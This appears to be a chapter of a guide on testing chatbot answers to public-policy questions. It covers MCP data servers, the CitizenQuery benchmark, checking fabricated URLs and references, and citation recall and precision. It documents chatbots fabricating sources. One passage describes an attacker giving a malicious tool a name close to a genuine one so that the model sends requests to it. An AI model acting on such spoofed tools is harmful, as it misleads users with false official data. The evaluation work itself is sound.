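This is strong evidence that the servers helped, because the model and the questions were the same with the server on and off. The figures that circulated afterwards are less reliable. For instance, FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* reports that accuracy rose from 0% and 2.1% to 95%. But the low figures come from ChatGPT and Gemini on retrieval questions, and the 95% comes from Claude on a different set that includes methodology questions. The comparison therefore mixes the effect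 of the server with the effects of changing the model and the questions.

Mendoza and colleagues also report in their summary a rise from 18% to 95%, which is closer to a fair comparison. The 95% matches the average of 100% for PLACES and 89.5% for USAspending. The 18% fits an average of 0% for PLACES and 37% (seven right answers out of 19) for USAspending. This kind of average gives the ten PLACES questions as much weight as the 19 spending questions. If every question counts equally, the rise is from about 24% to 93%.

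In the May 18, 2026 announcement *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) incorrectly write that the servers improved accuracy "by 95%". Accuracy rose from 18% to 95%, which is an increase of 77 percentage points, or a little over fivefold. A 95% improvement would have raised it only to about 35%.

Only 12 of the 19 covered spending questions tested what the server was for, because the other seven were about methodology, which chatbots could already answer from public web pages. Nineteen questions are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. Even if they had been a random sample of what people ask, 17 right answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 99%. The team chose the 19 because its tools could handle them, and it designed the PLACES questions partly to try out tools it had built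 for comparing areas, so the trial shows only that a server works well on questions that suit it.

The server did not improve accuracy on the three spending questions that its tools did not cover. Claude sometimes adapted an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer where it had previously given no answer. Across both databases, it declined to answer in only 3.4% of trials with a server, whereas in early tests without one, ChatGPT declined 22% of retrieval questions and Gemini 80%. If half of the public's questions fell outside the tools and the model got all of those wrong, its accuracy would be about 45% instead of 89.5%, and many of the errors would look as official as the correct answers.

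The reference answers also contain errors. One question asks which Florida county has the most adults with depression, and the key lists Bradford with 5,110 and Putnam with 14,934. But the same set of answers puts asthma in Miami-Dade at 9.0% of adults, or 193,043 people, which implies about 2.1 million adults. If just 1% of them had depression, that would be about 21,000 people, well above the figure for either listed county. The key seems to be based on the rate of depression, which is highest in Putnam, rather than the number of people, so a chatbot that correctly answered "Miami-Dade" would have been marked wrong.

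Another question asks for the difference in health insurance coverage between two counties. The key gives 7.9% as the difference between 13% and 4.9%, but the correct figure is 8.1 unless the 13% is rounded. Both questions are from the first round, so they do not affect the 95%, but they show why a tester should have someone else recalculate the key.

### Official servers now running

Several US agencies now offer their own MCP servers. According to FedScoop, the Census Bureau has published one that covers part of its data. In January 2026, the Government Publishing Office released another for GovInfo, its collection of congressional documents, federal laws and regulatory notices. This makes it possible to check answers about rules the same way as answers about numbers. Luke Keller, who leads the Census Bureau's work on AI, called MCP "one of many answers" to the problem of getting official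 data into chatbots.

At an online event in early 2026, Mendoza demonstrated the difference by asking Claude Sonnet 4 what percentage of adults in Worcester County slept too little in 2018. Claude searched the web, failed to open the dataset and gave instructions for finding the figure. With the server connected, it gave the figure at once, along with a confidence interval and the county's population. This matches what the trial found for the same model, although a single prepared example proves little.

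In 2025, connecting a server could mean downloading code, running it on one's own computer and editing the chatbot application's settings, which few members of the public would do. Results with a server therefore show what a model can do, while results without one are closer to what most users got at the time. Testers should report whether they used a server.

Testers should also record who ran the server. Mendoza and colleagues found several unofficial servers for Census data and one for USAspending, built without the agencies' involvement. These servers may contain mistakes or leave out context that the agency would include. An attacker can also give a malicious tool nearly the same name as a genuine one, so that the model sends its request to the wrong one. Mendoza and colleagues propose a central federal register of approved servers. The international bodies that sponsor SDMX have said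 they will investigate MCP too, along with a shared global collection of official statistics.

### Questions about rules

Many policy questions concern eligibility, deadlines and procedures, and the official answer is a paragraph of guidance. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes CitizenQuery-UK, a test made up of 22,066 pairs of such questions and their expected answers. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write the questions and answers for each page. The model wrote the questions in the voices of people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers modelled their style on posts from online forums such as Reddit.

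A model wrote the reference answers, and three people reviewed a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs, less than half a percent of the total. Majithia and colleagues assume that each reference answer accurately reflects the gov.uk page it is based on. They acknowledge that the answers go out of date as gov.uk changes.

Grading a paragraph is harder than grading a number. A small classifier first removes abstentions. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each reply into separate claims and checks each claim against the facts in the expected answer. The score combines two measures:

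precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer contains ten facts and a chatbot makes 12 claims, nine of which have support. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is 0.82. If the chatbot adds 12 claims that the expected answer does not contain, precision drops to 0.375 and the score to 0.53, even if all 12 are true. The score therefore measures agreement with a short official answer, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the reply was false.

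Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models, once with basic instructions and once with three sample questions and answers added to the prompt. In the table, "Extra claims" is the average number of claims in a reply beyond the number of facts in the expected answer.

| Model | Score, basic prompt | Score, with samples | Extra claims, basic prompt | Extra claims, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.863 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
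| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.840 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.797 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.860 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.803 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| o3 | 0.810 | 0.780 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.754 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.787 | 0.800 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.786 | 0.797 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.799 | 5.7 | 7.5 |

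The models almost never abstained. With the basic prompt, Kimi K2 had the highest abstention rate, 1.4%, and was the only model whose rate clearly exceeded the classifier's error rate of about 0.7%.

The ranking deserves some caution. Llama 3.1 8B came third in a test it also graded, and models sometimes favour their own output. OpenAI's four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3) answered only 500 questions each, against 7,355 for the others, so gaps of one or two hundredths between them mean little.

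Claude's result is also puzzling. To score 0.873, a reply needs a precision of at least 0.77. If the expected answer has ten facts and Claude makes about 27 claims, those ten facts must support about 21 of them. Either many of the claims restate the same fact or the grader was lenient. Majithia and colleagues compared 100 outputs with human judgments and found only minor differences, but that does not explain how ten facts could support 21 claims.

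Average scores also don't show how uneven the answers were. Half of GPT-5.2's replies scored above 0.956, but its average was 0.810 because a minority scored very badly. The Open Data Institute, the London research body behind the benchmark, gives examples of the mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. Someone who believed the first answer might pay for a needless court case, and nothing in either reply would have warned the reader that it was wrong.

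When the researchers added the three samples, the average score across the 11 models went from 0.813 to 0.810, with scores falling for six models and rising for five. The Open Data Institute also says that accuracy dropped when researchers forced the models to be more concise, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The researchers did not tell the models to be brief, and only six models made fewer claims with the samples.

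Five of the six models that made fewer claims scored lower, and four of the five that made more claims scored higher. Shortening the replies may therefore have lowered accuracy somewhat, but the samples could also have changed the replies in other ways. A direct test would set a word limit and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

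## Checking whether the cited source exists

After grading an answer, a tester checks its sources, starting with whether they exist. A short program can do this for most web addresses. A report or paper that a chatbot cites only by title, author and year takes more work to check, because no catalogue lists everything that governments and researchers publish.

### Requesting the page

Rao and colleagues checked web addresses in six steps:

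1. *Extract the addresses.* A program picks out every string in the reply that begins like a web address, or reads the addresses from the data that the search tool returns alongside the reply.
2. *Request each one.* The program first asks the server only for the header of the page, which is quick. If the server refuses that kind of request, the program asks for the whole page.
3. *Read the status code.* The server answers with a three-digit number. Code 200 means that it delivered a page, and 404 means that it found none. All codes from 400 to 599 report some kind of error, and a server that never answers also counts as a failure.
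4. *Set aside code 403.* This code means that the server refuses access. Publishers often send it to programs while showing the page to people, so it is not a sign that the page is missing.
5. *Look for an archived copy.* For each failed address, the program asks the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, whether it ever saved a copy.
6. *Classify.* An address that works is live. One that fails is stale or fabricated, depending on whether the archive has a copy. Blocked pages and unclear replies are best labelled unknown.

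How blocked pages are counted can change the result a great deal. Of the addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.0% returned code 403, mostly from academic publishers. Counting them as failures would raise that model's share of non-resolving URLs from 9.4% to 26.4%. Similarly, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's addresses led to Reddit, which blocks programs that send many requests quickly. Rao and colleagues opened some of the Reddit links by hand, found that they worked, and counted all of them as live. Counting them all as failures would have raised GPT-5.1's rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

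They also loaded 600 unclear addresses in a real browser. Of the 383 that had returned code 403, only 0.3% turned out to be dead. But about 84% of the 383 showed only a paywall or a robot check, which a site can show for any address, including one that never existed. A tester with a few hundred links should open the blocked ones by hand.

Code 200, which means success, can also be misleading because some sites return it even when they show a "not found" page or redirect the visitor to the front page. The program then counts a fabricated address as live.

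### How often cited addresses fail

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. One of them, DRBench, has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and another team had already collected 23 systems' answers to them. Rao and colleagues report 53,090 addresses, but the ten systems they analysed, shown in the table, account for only 23,269, so the larger figure probably covers all 23 systems.

| System | Type | URLs | Non-resolving | Fabricated | Stale |
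|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | Deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
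| GPT-4o mini search preview | Search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | Search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | Deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The paper reports that 3–13% of cited addresses are fabricated and 5–18% do not resolve. Gemini's deep research agent cited 113 addresses per task, so an average report contained about 15 with no trace of ever having existed.

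The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 these questions, all with web search, and collected 168,021 web addresses. Overall, 8.2% of the addresses did not resolve. The rate was 9.4% for Claude, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini. Gemini's rate is below the range stated in the paper. Rao and colleagues do not report how many of the addresses that failed to resolve were fabricated.

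The ExpertQA rates also measure something slightly different, because Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the search data that came with each reply. For GPT-5.1, they used the list of sources its search consulted, and for Claude, they used the search results. Many of these pages may never have appeared in an answer. Search results are rarely invented, so most of these failures are probably pages that have since disappeared or requests that went wrong.

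Taken together, deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, against 4.8% for search-augmented models, but the gap comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. Google's agent fabricated 13.3%, against 4.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent fabricated less than the company's search models did (3.5% against 5.4–8.8%). Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it opened, though they could not inspect the system to confirm this. Two agents are too few to show that running many searches causes fabrication.

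In ExpertQA, the share of URLs that did not resolve also varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. It was 6.2% in economics, the field closest to many policy questions, and 10.8% in medicine. Among the chatbots, Claude's share varied the most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Some of this variation may reflect how long pages last, since health organisations often move or replace their guidance. Policy answers also contain fabricated URLs, and Just Facts counted 86 in its own audit.

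An earlier test could catch errors that a check of status codes misses, because the researchers knew each article's correct address in advance. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still fabricated links, and they sometimes cited copies of the article on other sites. Rao and colleagues' procedure would accept such a copy because it returns code 200. The tools included ChatGPT Search, Grok-2 and a trial version of Grok-3, and the findings apply to those products as of early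 2025.

### Whether the fabricated rate is a lower bound

Gaps in the archive inflate the fabricated rates that Rao and colleagues report. If the archive never saved a real page that has since disappeared, their procedure counts its address as fabricated rather than stale. They acknowledge this in their footnote on definitions, but they also call the rates "conservative lower bounds", partly on the grounds that gaps could make them mistake fabricated addresses for stale ones.

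Some arithmetic shows how much it could matter. Suppose the archive saved a fraction *a* of the real pages that later disappeared. The stale share in the table is then only that fraction of the true one, so

true fabricated share = non-resolving share − (stale share ÷ *a*)

Of all the addresses OpenAI's agent cited, 10.1% did not resolve, including 6.6% that had an archived copy. The published fabricated share is the remaining 3.5%, which assumes that the archive saved every page that once existed. If it saved only 80% of the pages that have since disappeared, the share falls to about 1.9%, and if it saved 65%, the share falls to zero. The results for the Claude models are about as sensitive to this assumption. Google's agent is less sensitive, and its fabricated share would still be 12.0% with 80% coverage and 10.5% with 65%.

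For the four OpenAI search models, the correction changes nothing, because the archive had no copy of any of their roughly 110 failed addresses. If those had been real pages that went offline, the archive would probably have saved at least a few. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote the addresses without relying on search results. The cause could also be technical, because some tools add tracking codes to their links, and the archive may have a page but not under that exact address.

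Two further errors push the rate up. Rao and colleagues counted connection failures as non-resolving, but about half of those they retried in a browser came from working sites. Because the DRBench answers already existed, some pages may also have disappeared between the answer and the check.

Other errors lower the measured rate. A fabricated address isn't counted if the site blocks programs or reports success for every request. From their browser test, Rao and colleagues estimate that about 650 of 29,384 addresses (roughly 2%) were dead but had been classed as unknown, though not all of those would be fabricated. The errors in the two directions may be similar in size, so the rates are better read as estimates than as lower bounds. The 13.3% for Google's agent is robust, but the 3.0–3.5% at the bottom of the range could be mostly pages that were never archived.

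### Giving the model a link checker

A chatbot can check its links before it replies, using the same program that would find dead ones afterward. Rao and colleagues released such a program, urlhealth, which is 83 lines long. It labels an address live if the server returns code 200. If the server returns 404, urlhealth labels the address dead when the archive has a copy and probably fabricated when it does not. It labels all other addresses unknown.

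The researchers gave the tool to the three ExpertQA models and asked 435 of the questions. Each model could check its addresses, replace any the tool flagged, and check again, for several rounds if necessary. Gemini had to write its answer first and check it in a separate step because Google's interface did not allow search and outside tools at the same time. The table compares the stated results with the paper's breakdown of outcomes.

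| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after, as stated | Dead or probably fabricated, in the breakdown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The stated rates imply 26-fold, 79-fold and 6.4-fold reductions. The breakdown instead shows reductions of about sevenfold for GPT-5.1, ninefold for Gemini and tenfold for Claude, and GPT-5.1's rate does not fall below 1%. The breakdown may include addresses that the models proposed and later dropped, but that would not explain why Claude's rate is lower in the breakdown. By either set of figures, the tool removed most of the broken links.

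The large unknown category also includes some dead addresses. In the browser test, 11% of unknown addresses were dead. If the same holds here, another 2% of the addresses from GPT-5.1 and Claude were dead, and about 1% of Gemini's.

GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, benefited less from the tool. In a preliminary trial, it called the tool but proposed the same flagged addresses again. After up to 14 rounds, its answers still contained 48 fabricated addresses, and 7.5% of its final addresses did not work.

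The tool also can't measure the quality of a replacement source, so a model passes if it swaps a fabricated URL for any live page on the subject.

### Matching a reference against catalogues

When a chatbot cites a report or paper without a web address, the tester has to find a record of it. Many scholarly works have a *DOI* (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register and that leads to the work's current web page. A working DOI is weak evidence that the cited work exists, because it may lead to a different work. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders and found that 35 of its 176 citations were fabricated. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles.

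The checker therefore has to compare the record behind the DOI with the citation. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a careful way to do this. If the DOI leads to a work with the cited title, the reference passes. If the DOI is missing, broken or belongs to something else, the program searches for the citation in Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. It scores each title it finds by how few single-character changes would turn it into the cited title. A score of 85% or more counts as a match. If the score is between 50% and 85%, the program treats it as a partial match, compares the authors, and then passes the citation to a person.

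Similar titles are a particular problem with official publications, because many appear every year under the same name. "Education at a Glance 2025" and "Education at a Glance 2026" differ in one character out of 26, so they are 96% alike. İlter also requires each important word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record, but only checks words of at least five letters, which excludes four-digit years. The tester must compare years separately, or a chatbot that cites a nonexistent edition will pass.

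It is just as easy to make the opposite error and call a real report fake. Government reports often have no DOI, and scholarly catalogues frequently omit technical reports and theses. A citation can also reasonably list the author as a ministry, one of its offices or the contractor that wrote the text.

Working papers have catalogue entries, but their titles, authors and dates can change before publication. In June 2023, Joy Buchanan and Olga Shapoval posted "GPT-3.5 Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations". A journal published it in 2024 with a third author and a title that began with "ChatGPT". A program that compared a citation of the working paper with the record of the published version would find a similar title but different authors and a different year, as it would for many fabricated references.

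For an official report, the tester should therefore search the agency's own website, look for the report's series number and check the web archive for a page that has moved. Until someone has done this, the source should be labelled "not found" rather than "fabricated". İlter also uses the label "not checked" when a catalogue failed to respond.

### How a checker can invent fake references

İlter learned these precautions from a mistake. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source, and blamed this on AI. After a reader asked how the figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of errors, İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the result in November. The corrected rate is 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012.

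Most of the false alarms arose because the first program read the references from PDF files, where the spaces between words can disappear. When a DOI ran into the text after it, the program looked up the whole string, failed to find it and recorded the DOI as hallucinated. Of the 154 citations that it labelled as broken links, 116 had text stuck to the end in this way. None of the 939 citations that it flagged was a fabricated reference. Of these, 652 were real works that a better program could verify automatically, and another 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables and captions.

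The first program also missed all 13 real fabrications. It had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the fabrications.

For the second version, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and reviewed 326 doubtful ones by hand, with help from Claude. Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls *chimeric references*, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One adds "with GPT-4" to the title of a real paper on a method called Self-Refine and lists invented authors, but it would pass a check of the identifier alone because it gives the real paper's identifier.

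Even the improved program found few of the 13 fabricated references on its own. It classed eight of them as partial matches, along with hundreds of real works with slightly different titles. Comparing authors flagged 67 references, but only four were fabricated. İlter found the rest by reading the entries. The final count is somewhat uncertain because no second person checked the verdicts, and İlter made 280 of them without a separate search for the work. But errors in those verdicts could hardly bring the rate back near 17%.

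A chatbot test usually produces hundreds of references rather than thousands, so a tester can look up every apparent fabrication by hand before publishing a number. The replies are also plain text, so a tester who saves them unaltered avoids the problems with PDF files.

### Invented papers in economics

The 0.14% figure is for papers whose authors had a chance to remove bad references. Chatbots' unedited lists are much worse, as tests by Buchanan and co-authors show. They wrote prompts at three levels of detail for every category in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification of economics. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023), the broadest prompt was for a summary of work in the whole category. The next was about a well-known topic within it, and the narrowest was about something specific, such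 as how the car industry has changed as the supply of electric vehicles grows. All three included a request for citations from published papers.

*ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations* (Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval, 2024) reports that more than 30% of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, and over 20% of GPT-4's. The models invented more references as the prompts became narrower. *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, by Buchanan, reports that only 57% of GPT-4's references were real at the narrowest level. Linardon and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of citations on depression, which is heavily studied, and 28–29% on binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder. A question about one county's road budget is even narrower, so chatbots will probably invent more references for it than for a question about national totals.

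Buchanan expected developers to fix the problem quickly. In April 2025, the team ran the same prompts on GPT-4o with web search, and at least a third of the references were not real, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*. The model also cited sites such as Investopedia, a financial reference site, although the prompt asked for published papers. The team may have counted errors differently in the later study, so the results don't show that web search made the problem worse than it was with GPT-4.

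Rao and colleagues found that only 8.8% of the web addresses given by a search version of GPT-4o were fabricated. Their questions differed from Buchanan's, and so did the kind of citation. A model with web search can copy an address from its results. Buchanan's prompts asked for author, year and journal. A model can write these from memory, and it has to assemble them itself if the page it found does not list them. Testers should therefore report fabricated web addresses and fabricated references separately.

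Critics objected to the choice of model. One wrote to Buchanan that GPT-4o was so bad it was hardly worth using (*Hallucination as a User Error*, Economist Writing Every Day, 2025). The final version, which Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval published in the *Southern Economic Journal* in 2026, also covers GPT-5.1 with web search, which still produced nonexistent references. According to the abstract, which Buchanan posted on Economist Writing Every Day, models with web search did better than their predecessors, but error rates "remain high for scholarly applications".

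The way a tester asks for sources may also affect how many of them are fake. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation demands had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such demands more often made unsupported claims. The sample is small, and the automatic check against three catalogues may have wrongly flagged some real works. Still, a test that requires several sources for every answer may find more fabricated references than ordinary users would see.

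### Fabricated references in published papers

People do not always remove the references that chatbots invent. Some of these references have appeared in official reports, and two large audits published in May 2026 tried to count those in scientific papers.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for articles published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports totals of 2,471,758 papers and 125.6 million references. The audit covered only the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research.

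CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the reference as the paper gave it. When the two did not match, the program filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a wrong identifier if it found the work in any of them, and a fabricated reference if it did not.

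It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose steeply:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Topaz and colleagues report that the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. The share of papers affected grew about tenfold by early 2026. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, when papers written with the help of chatbots would have started to appear. The audit could not establish the cause of any single case, and some fabricated references may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

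The program's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the 4,046 references it called fabricated, or some 360, were probably real. Topaz and colleagues measured the precision on 500 records, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In that article, Ella Flemyng of the medical research network Cochrane complained that the published methods lacked detail. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

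The audit may have missed many fabricated references. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. A reader of Retraction Watch suggested that publishers' software often attaches such wrong identifiers by mistake. The audit left out 23% of references, including fabricated ones that had no identifier.

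The second audit supports this suspicion. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers, including a sample from PubMed Central. They treated the share they could not match before chatbots became common as the normal rate of errors and gaps in the catalogues, and attributed any later increase to language models. This method estimates the overall share of fake references without identifying which ones are fake. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

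By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv (a site for biology papers not yet peer reviewed) and 0.39% on arXiv, its counterpart for physics, mathematics and computing. It was highest, at 1.91%, on SSRN, which hosts the kind of law and social science working papers that policy reports often cite.

The two audits' estimates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 20. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 39 checkable references each, so its rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about one reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370. Their figure could be too high if the share of unmatched references rose for reasons other than fabrication. For instance, catalogues have had less time to list the recent works that recent papers cite, although the final Google Scholar search should have caught many of those. But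 the omission of references without identifiers probably explains a large part of the difference.

Neither audit reveals much about citations of government reports. The *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which most government reports would lack. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove references that did not look academic, because too many real ones had failed to match.

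## Checking whether the source supports the claim

After a tester confirms that a cited page exists, someone has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim. Chatbots do much worse on this check than on whether the link works. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. At least 94% of the links from each of the 11 leading models worked, but on average the cited pages supported only about 55% of those models' claims. The percentage of supported claims depends heavily on how the tester splits the answer into claims and how much of each source they read.

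### From an answer to a verdict

The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Pair each claim with the citations attached to it.
3. Fetch each cited page and save a copy, because pages change.
4. Ask whether the page alone supports the claim.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for the last step. The tester puts "According to this source" before the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence. The paper calls a claim that passes *attributable to identified sources*. The test does not check whether the claim is true, so even a correct figure fails if the page does not support it.

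A claim must also make sense by itself. A tester can't check "It rose by 12%" without first rewriting it as "The city's housing budget rose by 12% between 2023 and 2024". *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls splitting a sentence *decomposition* and restoring the missing context *decontextualization*.

Splitting a text into claims without restoring their context can make a true claim look false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a man named John Smith who talked about government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim leaves out the podcast, a checker may find that Smith took the opposite view on health care and wrongly reject the claim. Splitting too little causes the opposite error. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring mistake was to accept a claim with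 several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that testers still use:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

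Almost every statement about the world needs a citation under this definition, even an obvious one. A citation counts if it supports the whole claim by itself. If none does, a citation that supports part of the claim counts as long as the claim's citations together support all of it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a city's housing budget and gets an answer of four sentences, with links to pages A to D:

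| Sentence | Cited | What the cited pages show | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The city spent $82 million on housing in 2024. | A | $50 million for rent subsidies in 2024, and nothing about other programmes | No |
| 2. This included $50 million for rent subsidies and $18 million for shelters. | A, B | A: $50 million for rent subsidies in 2024. B: $18 million for shelters in 2024 | Yes, by A and B together |
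| 3. It also included $12 million for home repairs. | C | $12 million for home repairs in 2023 and $14 million in 2024 | No |
| 4. The council approved the budget in November 2023. | D | Minutes of the vote in November 2023 | Yes |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Page A is cited twice, so there are five citations. Three of them contribute support (A and B in sentence 2, and D), so precision is 3/5, or 60%.

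The $12 million for home repairs is wrong because the chatbot took the 2023 figure from a page that also gives the 2024 one. The $82 million total also failed the check, but it is right if the city has only these three housing programmes, since $50 million, $18 million and $14 million add up to it. A reader who follows the link will find $50 million and may conclude that the chatbot inflated the total. Liu and colleagues warn that their measures show whether a reader can verify a statement, not whether it is true.

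Both measures are needed. If the chatbot deleted the two bad links, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% because the two sentences would still lack support. Attaching every page it could find to every sentence might raise recall but sharply lower precision.

The results also depend on how the tester splits the answer into claims and pairs those claims with links. Liu and colleagues counted whole sentences, as the table does. If the tester splits sentence 2 into a claim about subsidies and another about shelters, three of five claims have support and recall rises to 60%. If the tester then pairs both links with both claims, only three of the seven pairs show support, and precision falls to 43%. The answer and the pages are the same in each case, so a published score means little without the splitting and pairing rules.

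### Early results

Between late February and late March 2023, Liu and colleagues asked four search chatbots 1,450 questions each, and 34 trained annotators graded the replies. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat accounts for much of the low first figure, because citations fully supported only 11.1% of its sentences, compared with an average of 65% for Bing Chat, NeevaAI and perplexity.ai.

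High citation precision did not guarantee a useful answer. Bing Chat had the most precise citations (89.5%) but the lowest usefulness ratings, partly because it often copied from its sources. When Liu and colleagues asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that its sources supported but that did not answer the question.

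Because human grading is slow, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark that automates it with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. On the hardest of ALCE's three question sets, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support from the passages they cited.

ALCE also shows that testing only the accuracy of answers can miss nearly all of the difference between answering from sources and adding them afterwards. When ChatGPT received five relevant passages before answering, it gave 40.4% of the expected facts, with a citation recall of 73.6%. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, it gave almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%), but citation recall dropped to 26.7%.

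The method is still in use, although these models are long out of date. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) lists nine studies that reused ALCE, and *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) credits ALCE as the source of claim-level precision and recall.

### SourceCheckup and its human check

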